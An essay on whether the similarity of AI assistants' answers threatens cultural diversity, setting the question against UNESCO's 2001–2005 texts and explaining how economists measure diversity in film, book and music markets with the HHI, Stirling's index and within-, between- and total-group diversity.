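# AI assistants and cultural diversity: measuring how alike their answers are and testing UNESCO's concern about globalisation

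## The concern about similar answers, and what UNESCO feared from globalisation

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and write or edit text in conversation; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best known. More than a billion people use them. Their answers to open questions (those with many good answers) tend to be more alike than different people's answers. Some researchers worry that habitual use will make people write and think more alike and reduce the differences between cultures. Between 2001 and 2005, the member governments of UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, adopted three international texts on cultural diversity and heritage, partly because of a similar worry about how a global economy was affecting both.

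In *Lessons Without Borders*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked readers in 14 countries, "What is the moral of this story?" They used translation software to put plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each country, into all 14 languages. Three readers for each story in each language wrote down the lesson they drew, which gave 588 lessons in all. The researchers then gave several AI models the same task, with an instruction to answer as a native speaker from the country concerned. For a novel from Egypt, OpenAI's model GPT-4o produced "The pursuit of truth and inner freedom requires courage" as an Arabic speaker and "The search for truth and personal freedom may require courage" as a Czech one. Even two human answers to the same story that the researchers picked out for their similarity were less alike than these. An Italian reader said the meaning of life comes from one's passions, while a Dutch reader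 said the search for it is nonlinear. For one of the 14 stories, 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals contained the word "justice".

People preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones when Wu and Piper asked them to choose, so bad answers do not explain the likeness. The model's morals were also closer to an individual reader's than readers' morals were to each other, as one would expect of something near the average. It is less clear how much *cultural* difference the model left out. On a similarity scale where 1 is the maximum, morals by readers of different languages scored 0.42 on average, and morals by readers of the same language scored only about 0.01 higher, a gap at the edge of statistical significance. So two readers from one country disagreed nearly as much as two from different countries, and most of the variety missing from the model's answers was between individuals. With only three readers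 per passage, though, the study could easily have missed subtler national patterns.

### From base model to assistant

An assistant starts as a language model, a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word (or piece of a word) that might come next. Developers train the model on an enormous body of text until it predicts well, and the result is called the base model. A base model continues text and has no particular tendency to converse. If the text is a question, it may well add more questions, because questions often appear in lists. To produce a passage, the program picks the next word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so two people who ask the same thing can get different wordings.

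Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, a 2025 review of the problem, names the two usual stages. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests with suitable answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model generates several answers to a request, people choose the one they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more probable. When researchers call a model "aligned" in this context they usually mean that it has gone through such stages. The word carries no promise that its answers fit the values of any given user or country. ("Cultural alignment", a phrase in some titles, is something else: how closely answers match the values of a particular culture.)

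People can only choose among the answers they see. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some users would want a reply that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all the candidate answers are secular, the model can't learn from users' choices that the first group exists. The researchers tested how common this is using everyday requests, 21 models and nationally representative samples from five countries (15,000 people). People within every country differed widely in the values they liked to see in an answer. The models' answers in English were almost entirely secular and individualist, and their range covered only 41% of people's preferences. Some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. The models answered narrowly by default, but a simple request for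 four replies with diverse values produced many of the missing kinds of answer.

A fall in the differences among a set of outputs, people or groups is usually called homogenisation. The term means little without a stated comparison, because some similarity is expected. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same answer, and people who answer the same question will overlap somewhat whether or not a machine is involved. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) with human volunteers on open-ended requests in 13 languages. Repeated answers from one model had an average similarity of 0.857, against 0.657 for answers by different people. The researchers deliberately compared one model with many people because most people hear from many other people but consult the same model.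 Answers from *different* models scored 0.750, which is still above the score for people, but the gap is less than half as large.

Other work points the same way. For example, in *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers used a river or a weaver. But Davey and colleagues used different requests in each language, so their figures show how alike the answers are within Japanese or within Polish, but not whether the Japanese answers resemble the Polish ones. They also tested none of the closed models behind the most popular assistants.

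### From similar answers to cultural loss

To get from here to the claim that assistants erode cultural diversity, five things have to hold:

1. Assistants' answers are alike.
2. Many people rely on those assistants.
3. People take up what they read, so that an assistant's words, ideas or views pass into what they write, say or believe.
4. Differences between groups shrink as a result.
5. Something of value goes with those differences.

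Evidence that AI assistants give similar answers is not evidence that cultures are vanishing, but many writers on the subject move from the first claim to the second within a paragraph.

Very large numbers of people use AI assistants. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's users at 1.2 billion a week in September 2026. Google's parent company Alphabet reported on 28 October that the Gemini app had passed one billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). The two figures can't be added, because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both. Use is also concentrated. Rijo cites Comscore estimates that ChatGPT received 50% of American prompts to seven assistants in June 2026 and Gemini 30%. ChatGPT alone had 70% in January, so use is becoming less concentrated in one company.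 But a user who moves from one assistant to the other gets more varied answers only if the two answer differently. User counts also don't show what people ask for. Relying on an assistant for help with a eulogy may touch culture in a way that relying on it for a spreadsheet formula hardly does.

Showing uptake requires evidence about people. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, a 2026 study, cites an earlier experiment in which autocomplete suggestions led Indian participants to adopt American writing patterns, a form of uptake that would bring the two groups closer. But people's wording can become more alike without their ideas doing so. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined code that people submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The submissions grew more alike in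 their literal text. For instance, more of them used 42, a programmers' joke from a Douglas Adams novel, as the arbitrary starting number for a random process. Burtch found no sign that the contestants' approaches to the problems had converged.

Even if uptake is real and deep, it need not bring cultures together. Imagine that half the readers in one country see a story as a lesson about duty and half as a lesson about fate, while readers in another country are split between duty and love. If an assistant leads everyone in both countries to see duty, the countries become indistinguishable. If it leads everyone in the first country to see fate and everyone in the second to see love, each country becomes uniform and the two end up further apart. Individuals become more alike in both cases, but the difference between the cultures disappears only in the first.

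AI-generated stories can look very diverse if one counts national symbols and very similar if one compares plots. Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, had the model gpt-4o-mini write 50 stories for each of 236 countries. The Norwegian stories had fjords, and the Israeli and Palestinian ones had olive trees. But in nearly every country's stories, someone who lived in or had just returned to a small town or village settled a mild conflict by reviving tradition and organising the community. Bhatt, Milbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, found a similar pattern in children's stories written by five models for 193 nationalities. They removed the words most tied to each nationality until a trained classifier could no longer identify which country a story was for, which took only 9 to 17% of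 the vocabulary. The remaining text shared long runs of identical words. Both studies examined what models write on request, and neither tested whether people's own storytelling has changed.

The researchers closest to threatened cultures are among the more careful about claiming loss. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering*, a 2026 paper on the Hakka language and culture, reviews studies of convergence in AI-assisted writing and treats them as evidence of plausible mechanisms, "rather than as direct proof of minority-language decline". It also allows that AI help could lead to more writing in a minority language with little loss of variety. Even if differences were proven to be shrinking, people would still have to decide which ones matter, since many would mourn a language but few would mourn variety in the layout of business letters. That decision requires a standard,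 and UNESCO's member states have spent decades negotiating one.

### UNESCO's three texts

UNESCO's member states adopted the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* on 2 November 2001. A United Nations report described it as the international community's first ethical frame of reference to define cultural diversity as "the common heritage of humanity". The idea is that everyone has a stake in the variety of cultures, including those they do not belong to. The declaration is a statement of principle and does not bind governments.

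The Convention for the Safeguarding of the Intangible Cultural Heritage followed in 2003 and, as a treaty, binds the states that join it. It protects living practices that communities regard as part of their heritage and pass down between generations: oral traditions, performing arts, rituals and festivals, knowledge about nature, and traditional crafts. It includes language as the vehicle of this heritage. The drafters thought globalisation could open dialogue between communities but could also seriously threaten these practices, which can disappear when young people stop learning them.

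Trade was the main concern behind the third text. Many governments subsidise their own film-makers, publishers and musicians, or reserve broadcasting time for domestic work. *UNESCO's Convention on the Protection and the Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions*, a book on the treaty, explains that under free-trade rules any measure that distorts commerce counts as a barrier and may bring sanctions. The book compares the treaty with the Convention on Biodiversity, which tries to correct the harm that the same trading system can do to the environment. The European Commission (2005) described a "legal vacuum" in which binding agreements existed for trade, health and the environment, but none recognised the specific nature of cultural expressions.

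Drafting went quickly for a treaty. According to the United Nations, a group of experts produced a first text in May 2004, government experts revised it over three sessions, and the General Conference adopted it on 20 October 2005. The United States and Israel voted against it. The treaty protects the diversity of "cultural expressions", roughly the products of people's creativity that carry cultural content. Whether a conversation with an assistant could count as one is a separate legal question. McGonagle's *New Convention on Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005) lists recognition of the "distinctive nature" of cultural activities and goods among the treaty's aims. In practice, this supports governments that want to treat films differently from goods such as steel.

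In the preamble to UNESCO's *Convention on the Protection and Promotion of the Diversity of Cultural Expressions* (2005), the member states credit globalisation, and the communication technology behind it, with new opportunities for exchange between cultures, but they also call it "a challenge for cultural diversity" because of "risks of imbalances between rich and poor countries". This is narrower than the common fear that everything will become the same. A company with a large, wealthy home market can recover the cost of a film there and sell it cheaply abroad. Producers in a small or poor country then struggle to compete even at home, and in time fewer local films get made. Viewers there might still have a wide choice, but nearly all of it would come from elsewhere. Sameness and imbalance can occur separately, so anyone who applies UNESCO's concern to assistants has to specify which they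 mean.

The three texts also rest on different ideas of culture. The Declaration's preamble, reprinted in the review Culturelink, defines culture broadly as the whole set of a group's distinctive features, including art, literature and "lifestyles, ways of living together, value systems, traditions and beliefs". The wording goes back to a 1982 world conference in Mexico City and a commission's 1995 report, *Our Creative Diversity*. The 2003 Convention covers one part of culture in this broad sense. The 2005 Convention deals mostly with culture in a narrower sense, the works and services that people make and usually sell.

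An assistant's advice on how to apologise to a mother-in-law, or on what a story teaches, concerns culture in the broad sense. It could change how people in a country apologise or interpret stories even if the country's film and book markets stayed the same. But most studies have measured culture in the narrow sense, because films, books and records are separate titles, each with a country of origin and a number of copies sold.

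## How diversity is measured in markets for films, books and music

Economists who measure cultural diversity look at three properties. Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, gives the usual definitions. Variety is the number of kinds of thing, balance is how evenly the things are spread across those kinds, and disparity is how different the kinds are from one another. If any of these increases while the other two stay the same, diversity increases. Counting the titles in a bookshop measures only variety. A shop with ten thousand titles has low balance if it sells mostly one series of thrillers, and low disparity if all its titles are thrillers.

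Stirling, who works on science and technology policy, found these three properties under different names in ecology, economics and many other fields, and saw no obvious candidate for a fourth. None of them is enough alone. Twenty species of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller mix of insect, reptile and mammal species. An electricity system that takes 90% of its power from one of three very different sources might reasonably count as less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

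The approach reached UNESCO soon after the 2005 Convention, which calls on governments to share information about cultural diversity. Twelve experts met in September 2007 to look for ways to measure the diversity of cultural expressions, according to the UNESCO Institute for Statistics' *Final Report* (2007) and its accompanying papers. One of the papers was by Stirling. Another, Ranaivoson's *Measuring cultural diversity* (2007), reviewed definitions from biology, economics and sociology and proposed a three-dimensional one for culture. The institute later published Peltier and Benhamou's *Application of the Stirling Model to Assess Diversity Using UIS Cinema Data* (2011).

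### Shares, effective numbers and distances

Variety needs only a count. The crudest measure of balance is the largest share: if American studio films sell 40% of a country's cinema tickets and no other category sells more, the measure is 0.4, however the other 60% divides up. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every category. One squares each category's share, written p, and adds up the squares:

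HHI = p₁² + p₂² + … = Σ pᵢ²

Squaring and adding shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% gives 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. Economists often square the percentages instead, which multiplies the result by 10,000, to 3,000. A market scores 10,000 when one category has the whole market, so a high score means low diversity. Many economists regard a market that scores above 2,000 as concentrated.

The same sum appears in Simpson's *Measurement of Diversity* (1949), a one-page paper that ecologists still use. Simpson pointed out that the sum is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same group. In the example, two random tickets have a 30% chance of being for the same kind of film. Simpson also noted that the statistician Yule had used almost the same quantity, on a different scale, in a 1944 book on literary vocabulary.

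If a market has Z categories, the HHI is lowest when all the shares are equal, at 1/Z. A market with an HHI of 0.30 is therefore as concentrated as one with 1/0.30, or about 3.3, equally common categories. Ecologists call this number the effective number of species. Hill (1973), in *Diversity and evenness*, showed that a plain count of species, Simpson's index and another common measure, Shannon's entropy, all belong to one family and differ only in how much weight they give rare species. Because the HHI squares each share, rare categories barely affect it, and one with 1% of sales adds just 0.0001. Someone who mainly cares about whether films in small languages survive may want a measure that gives rare categories more weight.

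Economists call the diversity of what is on offer supplied diversity, and the diversity of what people take up consumed diversity. Lévy-Hartmann (2011), in *An Evaluation of the Diversity of the Film Market for Cinema*, measured both by sorting the films on sale on video in France in 2003 and 2005 into categories. The average HHI was 1,499 for the films on offer and 2,193 for the copies people bought, equivalent to about 6.7 and 4.6 equally common categories.

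The effective number takes no account of how different the categories are. Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, started from the opposite end and built a measure of the diversity of a collection from the distance between each pair of objects in it. But, as Lévy-Hartmann notes, Weitzman's measure ignores balance, so a kind of film that sells ten tickets counts for as much as one that sells ten million. Stirling's index combines all three properties. For every pair of categories, one multiplies the distance between them, d, by their two shares, and then adds up the results:

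M = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Suppose that thrillers and documentaries each sell half of the tickets and that the distance between them is 1. There is one pair, so M is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the two categories were three times as different, M would be 0.75, while the HHI would stay at 0.5. (Stirling counts each pair once. Counting it in both orders doubles every score and changes no ranking, and M is then the average distance between two tickets picked at random.)

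The index is also less sensitive to arbitrary categories. Suppose a statistician splits thrillers into "spy thrillers" and "crime thrillers", each with a quarter of the tickets, and judges that they don't really differ. The HHI falls from 0.5 to 0.375, and the effective number of categories rises from 2 to about 2.7, although people are watching the same films as before. M stays at 0.25, because the distance between the two new categories is zero.

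A low M may come from few categories, uneven shares or small distances, and the score alone doesn't show which. Leydesdorff and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity and Interdisciplinarity*, object that the index doesn't resolve how to combine variety and balance, and they measure the three properties separately on scales from zero to one. Stirling doubted that any formula could settle the matter and offered the index as a tool for exploring different assumptions. In a more general version, the user raises the distances and shares to chosen powers. If the power on the distances is zero, for example, only the shares matter.

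### Six European film markets

Lévy-Hartmann's main study applied the index to cinemas in Denmark, France, Poland, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom in 1998, 2001 and 2004. It started from a list of 5,650 films, compiled mostly from LUMIERE, a European database of cinema admissions. For each film, Lévy-Hartmann recorded about fifteen attributes, including the director, language, budget and presence of stars. Most were left out of the final classification because too many attributes would have left too few films in each category, and because some information, such as budgets, was too unreliable.

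The classification has nineteen categories. Eighteen are for recent sound films, which are sorted by their combination of nationality and language, by whether they qualify as artistic and, for American films in English, by whether a major studio or an independent company produced them. A film qualifies as artistic if the French art-house cinema association recommended it or, failing that, if it got good reviews. The last category holds silent films and any film more than three years old. Nationality is relative to the market, so a French film in French counts as domestic in Paris but foreign in Warsaw.

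Next comes the table of distances. Lévy-Hartmann compared every pair of categories on four attributes: cultural roots (nationality and language together), production structure, quality and age. An attribute that two categories share adds 0 to the distance between them, one on which they differ adds 1, and one that does not allow a comparison adds 0.5. Production structure often falls under the last rule, because it is part of the definition of only four categories. Here is what the rule gives in the French market for the distance between *Catwoman*, the study's example of an American studio film without a quality mark, and four of its other example films:

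| Film | Roots | Structure | Quality | Age | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Requiem for a Dream* (American independent, quality mark) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| *Vidocq* (French, no quality mark) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| *The Attack of the Giant Mousaka* (Greek, no quality mark) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| *Central do Brasil* (Brazilian, quality mark) | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

The final step is to put the distances and shares into Stirling's formula. For supplied diversity, a category's share is its share of the films released, so a film that ran for a week on one screen counts as much as a worldwide hit. For consumed diversity, it is the category's share of tickets sold. The results for all three years together were:

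| Country | Supplied diversity | Consumed diversity |
|---|---|---|
| France | 1.168 | 0.879 |
| United Kingdom | 1.108 | 0.600 |
| Denmark | 1.074 | 0.820 |
| Spain | 1.042 | 0.647 |
| Sweden | 1.008 | 0.760 |
| Poland | 0.932 | 0.802 |

The United Kingdom had the second most diverse supply of films but the least diverse ticket sales. Poland had the least diverse supply but the third most diverse ticket sales. A study of releases alone would therefore have ranked the two countries in the wrong order for what audiences watched. The classification puts Britain at some disadvantage, because two of the nineteen categories cannot exist in a country whose home language is English. But this affects the scores for both supply and ticket sales, so it is unlikely to explain why Britain's score is so much lower for ticket sales.

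Consumed diversity can be higher than the diversity of releases. If a country released nine American films for every French one and audiences split evenly between the two kinds, the tickets would be more diverse than the releases. In France, consumed diversity was lower, and most of the narrowing happened before anyone bought a ticket. For 2004, Lévy-Hartmann could also calculate the diversity of the copies that distributors sent to cinemas. The French scores were 1.178 for films, 0.914 for copies and 0.909 for tickets, so ticket sales were about as diverse as the copies in cinemas. The comparison is rough because the score for copies leaves out older films. Distributors also presumably send more copies of the films they expect people to want, so demand may still have contributed to the narrowing.

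Consumed diversity also varied a lot between years. For the six countries together, it rose from 0.627 in 1998 to 0.837 in 2001 and then fell to 0.754 in 2004. *Titanic* accounted for 13% of all tickets sold in 1998, while the top films of the other two years accounted for about 5% each. Lévy-Hartmann therefore declined to call the increase since 1998 a trend. Supplied diversity was much steadier, at 1.067, 1.112 and 1.121 in the same three years.

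The French culture ministry published the study, and according to its foreword the results tend to confirm "the excellence of the French diversity policy". Lévy-Hartmann was more careful, and wrote that the index gives levels of diversity but is not meant to explain the differences between countries. France may score well because of its subsidies or its large film industry and audience, or partly because the measure of quality gives weight to the recommendations of a French art-house cinema association.

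### When the dimensions disagree

France came first on nearly every measure in Lévy-Hartmann's study, which is unusual. In *Cultural Diversity in the Movie Industry*, Moreau and Peltier (2004) compared the film markets of the European Union, the United States, France, Hungary, Mexico and South Korea between 1990 and 2000, and found that a country's rank depended heavily on which dimension of diversity they used. A government or its critics can therefore choose the dimension that best supports their argument.

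Moreau and Peltier also found that supplied diversity was always higher than consumed diversity, and that places with more of one tended to have more of the other. They concluded that policies to support a diverse supply seem to match what consumers want. The British figures are a reason not to rely on that conclusion. A correlation across six markets can have large exceptions, and it can't show whether a wider supply broadens people's tastes or producers respond to tastes that are already broad. Diversity was also higher where film-makers received strong public support (France, the European Union as a whole and South Korea), but the comparison can't separate the effect of that support from the effects of other differences between the markets.

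The dimensions can also give conflicting results for a single country. Benhamou and Peltier (2007), in *How should cultural diversity be measured?*, studied French publishing from 1990 to 2003. They found that diversity increased when they considered variety alone, but taking balance or disparity into account led to the opposite conclusion.

Different measures of diversity can give conflicting results for the same market, as they did for recorded music in France. Bourreau, Moreau and Senellart (2011), in *Cultural Diversity in the French Recorded Music Industry (2003-2008)*, analysed CD sales during a period when the number sold fell by nearly half. The number of new albums released each week fell by around 30% overall, by 70% for the major companies and by 25% for independent ones. Yet the number of different titles that sold at least one copy in a week fell by only about 7% from its 2004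 level, because people went on buying older records. The number of titles that made up 80% of sales rose from 2,400 at the start of 2003 to 3,800 by 2008, so sales became more balanced by that measure, but the number that made up half of sales fell from 200 to 180. The biggest hits kept their share of sales, while moderately successful albums lost share to obscure ones.

These measures are still useful when they disagree, because they track different changes. A fall in new releases may call for a different policy than a fall in the share of the top hits. But a claim about "diversity" in general is hard to check until someone specifies which property changed, and whether it changed in what was on offer or in what people chose.

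### What the method needs

All of these studies depend on having separate works to count. A film has a title and a release date, and two people who buy a ticket for it see the same film. The works also need a known origin. A film's nationality and language are on record, although Lévy-Hartmann's classification still has to put every combination of the two into one of eight groups. (*Cold Mountain*, a drama about the American Civil War, appears as an English-language film from *outside* the United States.)

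Measuring consumed diversity also requires sales or audience figures, which are hard to get. Lévy-Hartmann found the number of copies in circulation for only two of the six countries, in two of the three years. No national film institute in Europe collected retail sales of videos, so the video study relied on a private company, GfK, which estimates national sales from shops' cash registers. The study left out films that sold fewer than 1,000 copies. The remaining films made up more than 96% of sales, so the omission hardly affects balance, but it could remove many of the rare titles that matter for variety. *Changing diversity of consumption in the book market* (2018), a French study that applies Stirling's three properties to book sales between 2007 and 2016, also uses GfK's data. Conversations with an AI assistant have no titles or box-office figures, and the companies that run the assistants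 hold the records.

Finally, researchers have to agree on how far apart the categories are, which is called disparity. Lévy-Hartmann calls it the most problematic aspect of diversity technically and the most controversial conceptually, and asks whether anyone can measure the distance between two films, or claim the right to. The distance between *Vidocq* and *Catwoman* is not a matter of fact in the way that their ticket sales are.

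The distances in the table above are easy to dispute. They put *Catwoman* further from *Requiem for a Dream*, another American film in English, than from a Greek comedy. If cultural roots counted double, the Greek film would be further away, at 2.5 compared with 2 for *Requiem for a Dream*. The scoring also doesn't distinguish degrees of foreignness, so the Greek and French films are the same distance from *Catwoman*, as is *Cold Mountain*. The arithmetic is correct, but whether the distances are acceptable depends on what kind of diversity a person cares about. Someone who worries about Hollywood studios crowding out independent film-makers might accept them, while someone who worries about small languages would want to change them, which could change the ranking of countries.

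Stirling argues that even a measure of only variety and balance depends on disparity, because nobody can divide things into kinds without first deciding which differences matter. Lévy-Hartmann's video study shows how much this decision can affect the result. Nearly 75% of the films on sale were more than three years old, and the cinema classification would have put them all in a single category for old films. The HHI would then have been at least about 0.56, equivalent to no more than about 1.8 effective categories. Lévy-Hartmann judged that this would distort the results, dropped age as a criterion and moved nearly all the old films into the other categories, which gave the same supply 6.7 effective categories.

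Weitzman's measure assumes a branching structure, like the family tree from which biologists can sometimes take distances between species, but films don't have one. An independent American drama resembles a studio film in its nationality and a Brazilian art-house film in its ambitions, and neither likeness takes priority. In music, Bourreau and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from sales data how much the contents of two albums differ, so they used indirect signs, such as how quickly the charts changed, how many artists shared the sales and how well small labels did. These signs are reasonable but can mislead, because a hundred artists can make very similar records. Researchers have since begun to compare songs by measurements of their sound, which removes some of the guesswork about genres, but they must still decide which features of the sound matter.

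Stirling proposes calculating the index several times, using distances that reflect different people's views, to see which conclusions hold every time. If one country scores highest under every plausible set of distances, the choice of set doesn't matter much. If the ranking changes, the disagreement is about which differences are important, and more data will not resolve it.

### National, inter-national and global diversity

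Researchers who agree on categories and distances must still decide whose films to group together. Lévy-Hartmann measured the range of films within each country, so the six scores do not show whether people in Denmark and Spain were watching the same films. *Cultural diversity and cultural trade* (2022) proposes three measures and applies them to the film industry in 37 countries and regions from 2009 to 2019. National diversity is the range within a country, inter-national diversity is the difference between countries, and global diversity is the range worldwide. The paper attributes part of the long dispute over free trade in culture to people using the word "diversity" for all three, and argues that lower trade barriers may increase some kinds of diversity while reducing others.

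If viewers in two countries of equal size watch only films from their own country, two viewers from the same country always see films of the same origin. National diversity is therefore zero, and the difference between the countries is as large as it can be. Two viewers picked at random from both countries combined see films of different origins half of the time.

Then the countries open their markets, and both audiences divide their time evenly between the two sets of films. Two viewers from the same country now see films of different origins half the time, so national diversity has risen, and the difference between the countries has disappeared. Global diversity is unchanged, because the two countries together still watch equal amounts of each kind. If one country's film-makers later go out of business and everyone watches the other's films, national and global diversity both fall to zero.

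## Applying those measures to conversations

To apply these measures to AI assistants, a researcher has to decide what counts as one item, what the categories are, how much weight each item gets, which people form a group, and what to compare the score with. Film researchers can largely get the answers from the industry's records.

### Items and categories

A film study can count films, but an assistant writes each reply afresh, so two people rarely get exactly the same text. Counting distinct replies would show almost unlimited variety even if they all gave the same advice. The item counted therefore has to be part of the reply, such as a chosen word, a claim or a recommendation, or something that sums it up, such as its theme. One-word answers are the easiest to count, but few real conversations consist of them.

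The choice of item can reverse the result. If five people ask how to make up with a sister after a quarrel, and each gets the same five suggestions, the effective number is 1 when the item is a reply, because all the replies are alike, but 5 when the item is a suggestion. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, notes that current models tend to pack several views into each reply and vary less from one reply to the next. Whether that is a loss depends on how readers use the list. It serves them well if they each pick a different suggestion, but if nearly everyone picks the first, the effect is much the same as offering only that one.

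Films also have a nationality on record, which allowed Choi, Min and Park to study the market share of domestic films in 30 countries between 2001 and 2013. An assistant's suggestion to apologise with a home-cooked meal has no comparable label, so researchers have to devise categories themselves, usually after reading the replies.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (Peter, Simperl and Devlin, 2026) shows how much work this takes. The researchers asked 29 models for the best or most promising solution to climate change, using 64 wordings 50 times each, which produced 92,800 replies. A separate model then picked out more than 95,000 key terms. A program grouped a random 12,000 of these by similarity, the researchers corrected and labelled the groups by hand, and the program assigned each remaining term to the closest group. This resulted in 48 topics, and a manual check found that 89% of the assignments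 were right. The errors hardly matter for the most popular solutions but could matter a lot for rare ones, since a few misplaced terms can make a topic seem to survive when it has disappeared.

Peter and colleagues derived the topics from the replies to avoid imposing their own idea of a climate solution. In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) would instead specify the differences first, arguing that diversity means something only relative to a stated context and that the people affected should name the differences that count. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote love stories about a nurse, who was typically a woman in a relationship with a man unless the opening specified otherwise. A researcher who sorted the stories by plot or setting could have found plenty of variety and missed this pattern.

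The measurement also requires distances between categories. Lévy-Hartmann filled in a table of distances between films by hand, but researchers who work with text usually use an embedding model, which turns each text into a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the average distance over all pairs of replies is the diversity score. Apart from a constant factor, this is Stirling's index with every reply as its own category. *A survey of diversity quantification in natural language processing* (Estève, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2025) examined 188 papers that quantified diversity. Of these, 52 used average pairwise distances and 78 used plain counts of categories. Only three measured balance alone, and none combined distances with the other two properties.

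There are two reasons to be careful with these averages. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, a 2026 benchmark of such scores, changed variety, balance and disparity one at a time and found that changes in disparity were the hardest to detect, which is a concern for a score based only on distances. The scores also did worse on natural text than on simulated data.

The other problem is that a score based on pairs can miss a claim shared by every reply, even if the distances are perfect. In *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019), van Dam gives an example about industries and occupations that also applies to replies and claims. Suppose three replies make three claims each. They might all share one claim and differ in everything else, or each pair might share a claim that the remaining reply lacks. Either way, any two replies share one of the five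 distinct claims they make between them, so the score is the same. But a claim that appears in every reply is a better candidate for a new orthodoxy than three claims that appear in two replies each. A researcher worried about orthodoxies should therefore count how many replies contain each claim, as well as average the distances.

### Weights

Studies of consumed diversity weight each film by its ticket sales. Most tests of assistants weight every question equally, so whoever compiles the questions in effect decides how much each kind of task counts. That choice matters because diversity differs so much between tasks. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that 13 models averaged 0.128 for arithmetic word problems and 0.397 for stories on an embedding-based scale of diversity. The same models would average 0.155 on a test with nine arithmetic problems for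 every story, and 0.370 if the proportions were reversed.

Realistic weights would have to reflect how many people use each assistant, what they ask it for, and in which languages. A model that few people use has little effect on what the public reads, however unusual its answers are.

The distinction between supplied and consumed diversity also needs adjusting, because an assistant has no list of releases. The nearest thing to supply is the range of answers it can give when someone asks for variety, and the nearest to consumption is what people get when they ask in their usual way. The models that Zhang, Milli and colleagues tested gave more kinds of answer on request, so an assistant may resemble British cinema, with a wide supply and narrow consumption. Researchers can also change the result by accident. When they run a model themselves, they choose how much randomness goes into each word,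 whereas users of the popular apps generally get the company's setting. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, switching base models from their recommended settings to less random ones lowered their diversity by 11%.

### Groups, and three kinds of diversity

A cinema ticket sold in Warsaw counts towards the Polish market, whoever buys it, but users of assistants can be grouped by country, language, religion or generation. These groupings don't coincide. Arabic, for example, is spoken in many countries, and many people write to assistants in a second language. The choice of grouping also determines where a loss of diversity will show up. If speakers of a minority language such as Hakka took up the majority's expressions, a study that grouped people by country would record less diversity within the country, while one that grouped them by language would record a smaller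 difference between groups.

Within-group, between-group and total diversity are the general names for what *Cultural diversity and cultural trade* calls national, inter-national and global diversity. Ecologists have a convenient way to relate them, which van Dam explains with plots in a forest. If one measures diversity in effective numbers, then

total diversity = within-group diversity × between-group diversity

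Between-group diversity is 1 if all the groups have the same mix, and it equals the number of groups if they are equally large and have nothing in common.

Suppose two countries of equal size use four expressions to console a friend. In country 1, 90% of people use expression a and 10% use b. In country 2, 90% use c and 10% use d. The sum of squares in each country is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so the effective number of expressions is 1/0.82, or 1.22. In the two countries together, the shares are 45%, 5%, 45% and 5%. Their squares add up to 0.41, which gives an effective number of 2.44. Between-group diversity is 2.44/1.22 = 2, as it should be for two countries of equal size that share no expressions.

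Suppose everyone relies on an assistant that draws on both traditions, and both countries end up with 40% a, 20% b, 30% c and 10% d. The squares add up to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.30, so the effective number is 3.33 in each country. Because the two mixes are identical, the effective number is also 3.33 for the countries together, and between-group diversity is 1. Total diversity has risen from 2.44 to 3.33, and people in each country hear a wider range of expressions than before, but nobody could tell from the expressions which country a person came from.

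Alternatively, the assistant might spread only country 1's habits, so that both countries use a 90% of the time and b 10%. The countries are again indistinguishable, but this time total diversity also falls.

| | Within each country | Between countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.22 | 2 | 2.44 |
| Both adopt the wide mix | 3.33 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Both adopt country 1's habits | 1.22 | 1 | 1.22 |

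The wide mix would look like a gain if a study reported only total diversity, and the two outcomes would look equally bad if it reported only between-group diversity. A study of country 1 alone would show no loss in either case, because diversity within country 1 rises under the wide mix and stays the same if country 2 adopts country 1's habits.

The economist Tyler Cowen, in *The Fate of Culture*, describes the same trade-off in art and music, where trade gives people more choice within each society but makes the societies more alike. Cowen sees no simple answer to whether the gain is worth the loss, and notes that some small cultures depend on a lack of internal diversity for the shared outlook that makes them distinctive. For them, a wider mix would not make up for losing that outlook. (*Rootless Cosmopolites of the World, Unite!* (2003), a review of Cowen's book, criticises it for never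 defining cultural diversity, a problem that explicit measures at least remove.) The worst outcome is possible in trade, too. Shin (2022), in *Cultural diversity and international trade in cultural products*, a doctoral thesis completed in 2015, found that all three kinds of diversity were declining in the film industry, and associated this with the growing accessibility of American films.

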